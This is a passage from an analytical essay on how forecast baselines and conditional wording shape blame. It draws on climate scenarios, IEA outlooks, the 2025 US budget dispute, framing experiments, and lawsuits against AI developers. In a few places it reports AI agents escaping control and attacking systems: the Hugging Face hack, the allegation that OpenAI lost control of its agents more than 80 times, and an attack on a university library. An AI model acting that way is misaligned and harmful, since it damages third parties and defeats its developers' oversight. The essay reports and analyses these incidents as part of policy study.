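By 2022 the IPCC had accepted that high-end scenarios are useful for exploring risk but are not typical "business-as-usual" projections, a conclusion quoted in Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*. Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* grants that the pathway's emissions are unlikely but defends using it to model local impacts. One physical argument for this is that warming could release extra carbon, for example from thawing permafrost, so the atmosphere might reach a high concentration with lower human emissions than RCP8.5 assumes. The pathway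 can therefore be a reasonable stress test for a sea wall even if it is a poor forecast of coal mining.

Some of the critics' evidence is now out of date. In 2019 Hausfather wrote that coal use had declined slightly since peaking in 2014. By 2024 it had reached a record high, according to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*. That is still far short of a 6.5-fold increase, but anyone who had treated the decline as the new trend would have been wrong within five years.

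### What the newest scenarios did with the highest pathway

The next IPCC report will use seven new scenarios, none with emissions as high as RCP8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judge that the high emission levels in the old scenarios "have become implausible", given the falling cost of renewables, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions. Their new High scenario sets emissions as high as they consider plausible and assumes that governments roll back existing climate policies.

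In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. SSP5-8.5 is the direct successor to RCP8.5.

| Scenario | Assumption about climate policy | CO2 emissions in 2100 | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | None | About 126 billion tonnes a year | 4.7°C |
| High (new) | Governments roll back existing policies | 55 billion tonnes a year | 3.3°C |
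| Medium (new) | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 34 billion tonnes a year | 2.9°C |

The designers also dropped no-policy baselines. They start from policies now in force and ask what would happen if governments strengthened, weakened or kept them. One reason to prefer this approach is that policies have lasting effects. Subsidies helped make solar panels cheap, and the panels would stay cheap even if every subsidy ended tomorrow, so abandoning climate policy in 2026 would not return the world to the path it was on in 2010.

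Only part of the fall in projected warming is progress. The gap between SSP5-8.5 and the current-policy path is roughly 1.7°C, and Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of it to real reductions in emissions. The rest exists because the old baseline was never very likely. Someone who had believed the "business as usual" label would therefore think policy and technology had prevented more than twice as much warming as they really had. Ord raised the same problem about falling estimates of existential risk.

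The new scenarios don't separate policy from trend either. Van Vuuren and colleagues describe the Medium scenario as "extending current policies and trends into the future", so it is conditional on both. The High scenario requires the present rapid growth of renewable energy to slow substantially, so it combines pessimism about policy with a break in a trend. They give no probabilities for any of the seven scenarios and call plausibility "a subjective judgment". They don't regard Medium as the most likely outcome, but many readers will probably assume it is, because it is in the middle and includes familiar policies.

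Another condition of all seven scenarios is that they leave out the damage that warming would do to economies and societies. The designers omitted it because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. The omission matters most in the High scenario, where people go on producing and emitting as if the heat did them no harm.

### The International Energy Agency's two policy scenarios

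The IEA, which advises governments on energy, handles the ambiguity of "present policies" by publishing two scenarios. The Current Policies Scenario counts only laws and measures already in place. The Stated Policies Scenario also counts policies that governments have formally proposed and official strategies that indicate where policy is heading. Neither assumes that countries meet aspirational goals such as those in the Paris Agreement, and the agency says neither is a forecast.

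These are the main differences in the 2025 edition of its *World Energy Outlook*:

| | Current policies | Stated policies |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers to new technology | Higher | Lower |
| Electric share of new car sales | Levels off at about 40% after 2035 | Above 50% by 2035 |
| Oil demand | Rises from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050 | Levels off at 102 million around 2030, then slowly declines |
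| Warming by 2100 | 2.9°C | 2.5°C |

Between the scenarios, the agency changes both the list of policies and how easily new technology spreads. The 0.4°C difference is therefore not the effect of the extra policies alone, and the published totals don't separate the two effects. The Delphi study has a similar problem because some of its experts assumed slower AI progress in the scenario with mitigations.

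The International Energy Agency dropped its Current Policies Scenario after 2019, saying in 2020 that it was "difficult to imagine" such a path prevailing. It brought the scenario back in November 2025. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reports the agency's explanation that the scenario was worth revisiting now that the world had moved past the pandemic.

Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*, put more weight on American pressure. The United States provides 14% of the agency's budget, and some Republicans had complained that its projections of a near-term peak in oil demand discouraged investment in fossil fuels. The House committee on energy and commerce had pushed for the scenario's return (The Irish Times, *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change*, 2025). The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, had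 called the idea of a peak in oil demand "nonsensical" (OE Digital, *IEA's Bullish Oil Scenario a Wake-Up Call for Climate Action*). This pressure came before the decision, but that doesn't establish that the agency would otherwise have left the scenario out. An American think tank, the National Center for Energy Analytics, welcomed the result in its report *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*.

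Objections also came from the other direction. American critics had described a future without the planned policies as likely and as "business as usual". Evans and Nam reply that the Current Policies Scenario is not business as usual, because governments all over the world abandon their plans in it. In the scenario, Japan and South Korea don't carry out their latest electricity plans, China gives up its provincial targets for clean power, and California lets its clean-energy targets lapse.

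The IEA agrees that "business as usual" is misleading here. New energy technologies are already spreading quickly, so business as usual would mean that they keep spreading, in some cases faster. New renewable installations set a record in 2024 for the 23rd year in a row. In the Current Policies Scenario, however, annual additions of solar power stay at about today's level until 2035. To hold the laws fixed, the agency had to assume that a trend of more than two decades weakens. The International Institute of Refrigeration's summary of the outlook nevertheless calls both policy scenarios "business-as-usual".

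Fatih Birol, the agency's director, told reporters that some people find the revived scenario very optimistic and others very pessimistic, and that the agency doesn't assign probabilities to any of its scenarios. Not assigning probabilities keeps the agency out of the argument about which future is likelier. It also lets oil companies and climate campaigners cite the agency for whichever scenario suits them.

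The 2026 outlook keeps both scenarios. Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, reports that the main scenarios changed little despite the Hormuz crisis, which the IEA considers the largest energy shock ever. The agency added a separate case in which governments respond further to the crisis and oil and gas use falls more steeply as a result. In effect, this separates the response assumption from the baseline, so readers can see how much of the projected decline depends on it.

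### The American dispute over expiring tax cuts

In the 2025 fight over the American federal budget, the two sides could agree on every forecast and still disagree about what a law cost, because they measured the cost against different baselines. In 2017 Congress cut individual income taxes but let most of the cuts expire at the end of 2025, which helped keep the law's official ten-year cost to about $1.5 trillion. In 2025 the Republican majority wanted to make the cuts permanent.

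The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, normally uses a current-law baseline. If a tax cut is due to end in 2025, the baseline shows taxes rising in 2026, and any extension counts as a new cost. In May 2024 the office estimated that extending the expiring parts of the 2017 tax law would add about $4.6 trillion to deficits over ten years, including interest. A current-policy baseline assumes that current tax rates will continue, so extending them counts as costing nothing.

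At the end of June 2025 the CBO published estimates of the Senate's bill on both baselines. The bill would increase deficits by about $3.3 trillion over ten years relative to current law, but reduce them by about $0.5 trillion relative to the current-policy baseline that Senate Republicans had requested.

Both figures describe the same debt, measured against different baselines. Suppose, for illustration, that deficits over the decade would total $21 trillion if the tax cuts expired, $24.8 trillion if they continued with no other changes, and $24.3 trillion under the bill, which also cut spending. The bill would then increase deficits by $3.3 trillion compared with letting the cuts expire, and reduce them by $0.5 trillion compared with continuing them. The government would have to borrow $24.3 trillion either way, so lenders had no reason to care which baseline the Senate used.

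Politicians cared a great deal about the baseline because it determines who gets the credit or blame. The senators who voted for the bill added trillions to the debt relative to current law, but saved half a trillion relative to current policy. Under the current-policy baseline, their opponents were the ones threatening Americans with a tax rise, because they resisted an extension.

Republicans made the serious argument that families experience the end of a tax cut as a tax increase, even when the law scheduled it. The CBO's usual baseline also treats expiring laws inconsistently, since it is required to assume that many large spending programmes, such as food stamps, continue after their authority expires. Democrats replied that the change hid the cost. Their stronger point was that the estimates for the two laws, taken together, would never count most of the cost after 2025. The 2017 estimate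 left it out because the cuts were due to end, and the 2025 estimate would leave it out because the new baseline assumed they would continue.

The Senate sided with the Republicans on a party-line vote, but Democrats had once used the same method. In January 2013 President Barack Obama signed a law that made most of a set of expiring tax cuts permanent. The CBO estimated that the law would cost about $4 trillion compared with current law. The White House presented it as raising more than $600 billion, because it compared the law with a future in which all the cuts continued, and the law let taxes rise on the highest incomes.

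The two American disputes of 2025 involved similar terms that treat expiring policies differently. In energy, "current policies" means only what the law already requires, so a clean-energy target with an end date lapses, whereas in the budget, "current policy" means what people are used to, so a tax cut continues past its end date. Republicans favoured both definitions, each of which made their preferred policy look better.

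### How far the precedents apply to AI

The baseline problem posed by expiring tax cuts also arises with AI. Developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities, largely by choice. If a legislature made those tests compulsory, the law would achieve almost nothing compared with current practice, because the companies were already testing. Compared with the previous legal requirements, it would achieve everything the tests achieve. A company that opposes the law will prefer the first comparison, and a legislator seeking re-election will prefer the second. The law's actual effect depends on how likely the companies were to stop testing without it, which neither baseline takes into account.

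A federal law that overrides state AI laws presents a similar choice of baseline. Supporters can point to the protection it adds compared with having no AI rules, while critics can point to what it removes from the state laws already in force. Campaigners for stricter rules also have an incentive to exaggerate the effect of legislation by using a baseline without voluntary safeguards.

AI baselines will also become outdated sooner. RCP8.5 lasted about a decade before its critics won the argument over its label, whereas one Delphi expert's "conservative" forecast for 2030 was within reach after about a year. AI forecasters could address this by dating their baselines, as climate modellers do. A reader in 2028 would know exactly what to update if a baseline were labelled "policies as of 2025" rather than "current policies", whose meaning depends on when it is read.

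Climate and budget forecasters had shared measurements that AI risk forecasters lack. Schwalm and the critics disagreed about RCP8.5, but they could check it against the same record of emissions, and the dispute narrowed to how much came from fuel and how much from land use. Climate models then turn emissions into warming with a stated margin of error. For the new High scenario, they give 3.3°C, with a range of 2.6°C to 4.4°C. In the budget dispute, one office calculated both figures, which showed that the choice of baseline changed the result by $3.8 trillion. AI has no agreed measure of harm that could serve the same purpose. METR's time horizons measure what models can do, not what damage they cause, and the test is no longer hard enough to measure the newest models.

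Computing power is perhaps the closest equivalent in AI to emissions, because inspectors can count chips and companies report what they spend on them. But a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 causes about as much warming as one emitted in 2030, whereas better algorithms let developers do more each year with the same chips. Capability could therefore still grow under a baseline that held computing power constant, and two forecasters who assumed the same amount of computing power could differ widely on the risk.

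## How wording and baselines assign responsibility

American senators fought over a budget baseline because it affected which party would look responsible for a tax rise. The condition in an AI forecast might affect blame in a similar way. Unlike "if AI capability keeps growing", the condition "if governments and companies adopt no new safeguards" names groups that could prevent a disaster. The hypothesis is that people who read it will blame those groups more if a disaster later occurs.

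No published experiment seems to have tested how wording and baselines assign responsibility in forecasts of AI risk. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on other subjects, such as one about a small fire in a restaurant.

### Sentences without an agent

In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky tested how much the grammar of an accident report matters by giving 236 Stanford students one of two accounts of an accidental fire. In one, Mrs Smith reached for a napkin and "toppled the candle", setting the tablecloth alight. In the other, "the candle toppled" as she reached, and the tablecloth ignited. Readers of either version could work out that she had caused the fire. Yet students who read that she toppled the candle blamed her more and wanted her to pay about $935 of the $1,500 damage, while the other group wanted her to pay about $690.

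Readers in a second study learned how much blame a panel had already given Mrs Smith, and the wording still changed how much they thought she should pay. In a third, nearly 600 people read about the 2004 Super Bowl, where Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. Those who read that he "ripped the costume" asked for fines 53% higher than those who read that "the costume ripped". The wording affected even people who watched the video.

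The effect has held up fairly well. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković et al., 2022) repeated the first two studies in English and Croatian. It reproduced the findings in English but got mixed results in Croatian, so the effect may be weaker when people read a forecast in translation. *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'* (Sudo, Durant et al., 2019) also found that wording affected how undergraduates assigned blame, and that the effect did not differ significantly with the race of the person in the story.

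Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021), in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, examined more than 22,000 posts on a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Posts that drew different verdicts also differed in how often the writers made themselves the agent or used the passive. But people who behaved badly may describe themselves differently, so this doesn't show that grammar changed the verdicts.

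Blame can also shape wording. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* describes a study in which people watched an event and then described it in their own words. Those who thought the damage was intentional were more likely to name an agent. A forecaster who already blames AI companies may likewise be more likely to name them in a forecast. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) warn that people are drawn to "fantastical stories about the manipulative powers of language".

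Applying these results to forecasts takes some care. Mrs Smith is one identifiable person who did something in the past, whereas an AI forecast concerns many organisations and an event that may never happen. The two forecast sentences also differ in meaning as well as grammar, because one assumes a trend and the other a policy. A forecaster could state either condition with or without an agent:

| | No agent | Named agent |
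|---|---|---|
| Trend condition | If AI capability keeps growing | If developers keep building more capable AI |
| Policy condition | If safeguards stay as they are | If governments and companies adopt no new safeguards |

The original hypothesis compares the top left of this table with the bottom right, so it can't separate the effect of grammar from the effect of the condition. A better experiment would show each of the four sentences to a different random group, with the same probability attached, and ask who would be responsible if the disaster happened. If only grammar matters, the groups that read the two sentences on the right should assign similar blame. Forecasters could then keep whichever condition they preferred and name the people their sentences leave out.

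### News about cases and news about trends

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar studied a related question about television news in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). He paid residents of Long Island, New York, to watch recorded news programmes that differed in one report. Some saw an "episodic" report about a particular case, such as one poor family, while others saw a "thematic" report on general trends and background for the same problem. Viewers then said in their own words who or what had caused the problem and who should fix it.

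Viewers put more of the responsibility for poverty on society and government after thematic reports, and more on poor people themselves after episodic ones. The effect varied by subject and was weak for unemployment, which viewers tended to blame on society whichever report they saw.

Iyengar's experiments pose a problem for the hypothesis. A trend-conditional forecast is closer to a thematic report than to an episodic one, and in the experiments, reports about trends could increase the blame on government. One explanation is that a thematic report has time to discuss causes, such as cuts to a welfare programme. The phrase "if AI capability keeps growing" gives no causes, so it may not have the same effect, but a long trend forecast that explains who pays for the chips might.

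The argument over OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face shows both kinds of framing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack on 16 November. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and calling the attack the "predictable result" of the company's culture. At a press conference, Bonta repeatedly made OpenAI the subject of his sentences, saying it built dangerous models, tested them without adequate controls and failed to contain them. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

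OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he also spoke of "misaligned model activity". Bonta's description of a case with a culprit and Pusateri's description of an industry-wide problem could both be accurate. Iyengar's results give some reason to think that Pusateri's description would lead people to look beyond OpenAI for someone to blame.

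### Omissions and defaults

The policy condition names governments and companies, but it describes something they fail to do. People often judge harmful omissions less harshly than harmful acts. In an experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), participants read about John, a tennis player who wants to beat a stronger opponent and knows that an ingredient in a salad dressing will make the man ill. In one version John recommends the dressing, and in another he keeps quiet when the opponent orders it himself. John wants the same result both times, but many participants thought recommending the dressing was worse.

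Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) replicated this with 313 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants held John more responsible when he acted, by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect roughly the size of the one in the candle study.

Naming governments in a policy condition may therefore increase the blame they get, while describing their conduct as an omission reduces it. "If developers keep building more capable AI" names both an agent and an act, so on this evidence it could attract more blame than the policy condition, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

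How much less people blame omissions than actions probably depends on whose job it was to act. Most people would blame a lifeguard who watched a swimmer drown more than a tourist who did the same. Regulators are more like the lifeguard, and the experts in the Delphi study assigned governments and developers of general-purpose AI high responsibility for nearly every risk. Ordinary readers may be less sure whose duty it is to prevent an AI disaster.

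Inaction can also escape blame because nobody notices that it was a choice. A default is what happens if nobody decides, and people tend to stay with it and judge the alternatives against it. Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people whether they would donate their organs. The share who agreed was 42% when people had to opt in, 82% when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 such comparisons and found a fairly large average effect, though it varied a lot between studies.

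These experiments measured what people chose, not whom they blamed, so their relevance to forecasts is indirect. A baseline resembles a default because it gives readers a point to measure from. One could report the blackout forecaster's estimates as "new safeguards would cut the risk from 15% to 5%" or as "refusing new safeguards would raise the risk from 5% to 15%". In the first version, a government that does nothing passes up an improvement, while in the second it triples the risk.

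Most forecasters who compare policies use the first version, since present policy is the natural starting point. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) found that people often take a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. An official "current policies" scenario may gain some approval in the same way, though this has not been tested. A forecaster could avoid favouring either policy by presenting both as decisions: "if Congress votes for the safeguards, 5%; if it votes against them or holds no vote, 15%".

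### What large companies acknowledge

Companies that appear in a forecast can also say publicly which risks they think concern them. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined how far the world's largest listed companies do this. They took the 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and a random 100 from the next 900, and collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model marked passages that acknowledged any of the 24 risks in the Delphi study, and people checked the classifications for every company. The researchers also emailed most of the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 responded.

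Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% interval of 54% to 70%. Discrimination was the most common risk, acknowledged by 41 of the top 100. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 35, perhaps partly because any company can be hacked.

Companies said much less about most of the other risks that experts consider severe. Four of the top 100 acknowledged dangerous capabilities, two acknowledged misalignment, and none acknowledged power centralisation or competitive dynamics. Across all the risks, the rank correlation between experts' severity ratings and how often companies acknowledged each risk was −0.16, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched. The interval, −0.54 to 0.28, is consistent with a modest link in either direction but not with a strong positive one.

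Saeri and colleagues also found no apparent relationship between acknowledgement and responsibility. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment, even though they build the models that might be misaligned. But a company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each extra point of vulnerability on the experts' five-point scale.

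Companies therefore seem more willing to mention harm they might suffer than harm they might cause. This fits an older finding that companies disclose what affects their own finances and neglect to disclose harm to others. Competitive dynamics are an example, because a developer can't easily acknowledge an unsafe race without describing its own behaviour.

There are more innocent explanations. Annual reports are for investors, who mainly want to know what could lower the share price. A company may also manage a risk without writing about it. The researchers searched for documents in January and February 2026, before the Hugging Face hack. They also left out unlisted companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders talk about catastrophic risk more than most.

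Requiring companies to report could change their behavior as well as their wording. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them publish the figures. It is uncertain whether reporting would reduce AI risks in the same way, since a company can measure its emissions far more easily than its contribution to an AI race.

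### Forecasts as evidence of what companies knew

Leaders who do speak openly may have their words used in a lawsuit. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with a community's health, safety or property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building AI that improves itself, developing artificial general intelligence, and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control.

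Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses forecasts to show what the companies know. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper that considered it plausible that AGI would arrive by 2030 and discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Elsewhere, the plaintiffs write that the risks will rise "as Defendants continue to increase the capabilities of AI systems", a trend condition that names the companies driving the trend instead of leaving them out.

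A published forecast can matter in court because liability often depends on what a defendant knew or should have expected. Negligence generally depends on whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Actual knowledge can also matter in public nuisance cases. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. A chief executive's estimate is better evidence of knowledge than a stranger's warning, which the company might never have read.

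A forecast's condition affects what the forecast proves. If an executive gave a 25% risk assuming no new safeguards, the company could reply that it has since added some. That reply fails if the 25% already allowed for those safeguards. The complaint states no condition for Amodei's figure. A trend-conditional warning may be the most awkward for a developer, because it shows that the company knew where the trend could lead while helping to continue it.

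Broad forecasts are still weak evidence that a company could have foreseen a particular event. "Really, really badly" could mean almost anything, and it would not have led anyone to expect an AI agent to attack a university's digital library, one of the incidents in the complaint. Earlier incidents are better evidence, and Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies more on them, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

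Courts have been sceptical of suits based on future AI harm. One judge told people suing over AI's risks that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting", and the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii quoted that remark in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer, had asked for an order keeping OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted better safety measures, and had cited warnings from industry leaders. The court dismissed the claims, most of them with permission to try again, because federal plaintiffs must show an injury that is actual or "certainly impending". It pointed to the words "could", "may" and "potential" in Hunt's allegations.

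The nonprofits may have an easier start because state courts don't have to apply the federal rule. But private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law normally have to show that they lost money or property. This may be why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

AI companies don't always accept forecasts of catastrophe as evidence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court*, OpenAI tried to exclude testimony from the computer scientist Stuart Russell by calling his views "speculative" and "alarmist". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a statement with Russell in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since a risk can deserve attention without being certain enough for a court, but they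 are hard to defend together.

As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims and no defendant had filed a response. The case had not established that any of the practices are unlawful, that executives' forecasts prove the knowledge the law requires, or that a judge could order a whole industry to stop. If the plaintiffs succeed by quoting candid estimates, company lawyers will have a reason to discourage such estimates. But companies that sell shares also have some reason to be candid, because they must tell investors about serious risks. The plaintiffs also quote Anthropic's share registration documents, in which the company warns that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for insurers to cover.

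### Who answers for a trend

A different worry about policy conditions is that they may move blame from developers to governments. "If governments do not act" could suggest that developers have no duty to be careful until a law requires it. When Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, Pusateri said that governments had "an important role to play in setting robust safety standards", which he wanted to cover the entire industry. Barmann notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both support a federal AI bill that Congress hasn't passed. A company might support such a bill because it wants the rules, because it wants someone else to be responsible, or both.

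Some critics think that warnings about the future already serve companies in this way. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that executives use potential threats to draw attention away from current harm. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* comes closer to the issue of trend conditions when it criticises the 2023 extinction statement for assuming that nobody can slow AI development, even though the signatories profit from investing in it. This criticism is unfair to the many academics who signed, but it is a reasonable challenge to the executives. The nonprofits object to the same assumption when they write that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

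Companies decide how much to spend on chips and when to start or stop training, so they are partly responsible for the trend in capability. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that, after Florida's request, Pusateri said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The request may not have caused the pause, but a forecaster who wrote "if capability keeps growing" that month was making an assumption about OpenAI's plans.

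A single company has much less control over the trend than the industry does. The judge gave this as another reason to dismiss Hunt's case, since rivals with similar systems could have carried on in Hawaii without OpenAI. Hunt had cited a Supreme Court case on greenhouse gases to argue that a court can act against a major contributor to a problem even if others remain. The judge replied that Congress had specifically authorised the kind of challenge brought in that case. Suing five developers at once, as the nonprofits have done, weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because none of the five is Chinese.

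Developers could slow down together, but that carries legal risk. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit, reported by CBS News, which alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development. Some of these companies are also being sued for continuing it. A government could resolve this conflict by setting a limit for everyone or by making such agreements legal, so it shares responsibility for the trend even though it trains no models.

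A forecaster who wants to show who is responsible for a trend could write "if the five largest American developers keep expanding their training runs at the 2026 rate, and Congress neither limits them nor lets them agree to slow down". This wording is clumsy, but it identifies who would have to change course and what each could do.

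## How readers react to conditional warnings

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied the condition attached to a forecast of AI risk. So nobody knows whether readers would notice a clause about the five largest American developers, remember it a week later, or support different policies because of it. Researchers have varied other parts of a warning, such as its date, its severity, the kind of harm, and the word used to express probability. Most of these studies suggest that a warning can change what people believe or worry about without changing which policies they support.

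### Warnings with different dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closest to testing this. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three forecasts of job losses from "transformative AI", dated 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the forecasts raised concern about unemployment caused by technology, but they didn't change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Earlier dates generally had no more effect than later ones.

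UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the most distant forecast date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang, who ran the survey in March 2024, suggest that people may have found that date more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, a trend condition could make a near-term forecast more credible by giving readers a reason to believe it, or less credible by giving them an assumption to reject. The experiment can't show which, because its forecasts differed in their dates but not in their conditions. The forecasts were also about jobs rather than catastrophe.

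Finding no effect on policy support is only moderately strong evidence that none exists. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points in a yes-or-no answer, but would often miss a smaller one.

### Messages about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the rise was 0.25 points on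 the same scale, but the result on a ten-point scale was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

Headlines about existential risk didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a result just short of statistical significance after correction. The third experiment found a tiny change in the opposite direction. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings of catastrophe might still draw funding and regulators' attention away from present harms, an effect that a survey of individuals can't detect.

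Hoes and Gilardi also asked about AI policies and a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article gives results only for beliefs. A British trial by the research group Social Change Lab measured willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online essay, reports that 3,467 adults took part in March 2026 and read about different harms from AI. Environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is scaled relative to the most motivating harm, so the 14 doesn't necessarily mean that only 14% of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

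The trial compared different harms, so it can't show whether "extinction if governments do nothing" would motivate people more than "extinction if the trend continues". It suggests that an experiment comparing conditions should use a less remote harm, or people may respond little to any version.

Messages about AI can change views on policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative unconditional statements about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidising AI-enabled technology, while negative ones increased support for regulation.

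Warnings of catastrophe may also do little to increase support for regulation, because many people already favor it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found broad support across seven countries, and the essay on extinction cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if capabilities developed more slowly. Researchers would therefore do better to ask about specific policies with obvious drawbacks. Extra worry could still matter politically, since an issue's weight in policymaking depends partly on how highly the public ranks it among other problems, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes.

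Focus groups suggest that a precedent may matter more than phrasing. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that participants in the first round dismissed catastrophic risk as conjecture. After the full extent of the Hugging Face hack became known, the firm replaced its references to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei with a simple account of the hack. Participants in the second round took future dangers much more seriously. This is weak evidence, because the second round may have drawn different people, and because the firm removed the references to three divisive executives at the same time as it added the hack.

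### AI described as inevitable

Someone who reads "if AI capability keeps growing" may conclude that it will keep growing whatever anyone does. No experiment seems to have tested whether describing AI as inevitable changes support for slowing it down.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) offers some evidence from United States Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often suggested that nobody could stop AI development. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal said of proposals for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The paper attributes Blumenthal's view to a belief in technological inevitability. That may be right, but a senator could also doubt that a pause would happen after seeing Congress fail to agree on other legislation.

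Calling AI inevitable could equally provoke resistance. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) contrasts the industry's message that AI is inevitable with a growing public backlash, and describes a graduation crowd booing a speaker who called AI "the next Industrial Revolution". The students may have objected to the forecast, to AI itself or to hearing about it at their graduation.

### Climate futures of different severity

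Climate researchers have tested whether people support stronger policies after reading about a worse future. Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026), in *The limits of alarm*, ran two experiments in Spain. In April 2024 they showed 3,019 people a graph of warming up to 2100, with a short text about its effects. The six versions ranged from 1.5°C of warming with 15% more extreme weather to 4°C with 200% more.

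Each participant then considered two of three policies: subsidies for electric cars, energy-saving renovations and new renewable power plants. They rated their support for state funding of each policy, and for higher taxes to pay for it, from 0 to 10. Neither rating changed significantly with the severity of the scenario. People on the left gave higher ratings than people on the right, but the two groups responded similarly to the scenarios.

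The second experiment, in 2025, gave all 3,997 participants the same warming figure, 2.5°C. Depending on the version, the text emphasised torrential rain, floods, wildfires, heatwaves or droughts, or mentioned no particular event. Only the wildfire and drought versions had significant effects on support for renewable power, and these effects were inconsistent and in opposite directions. With so many comparisons, they could easily be due to chance.

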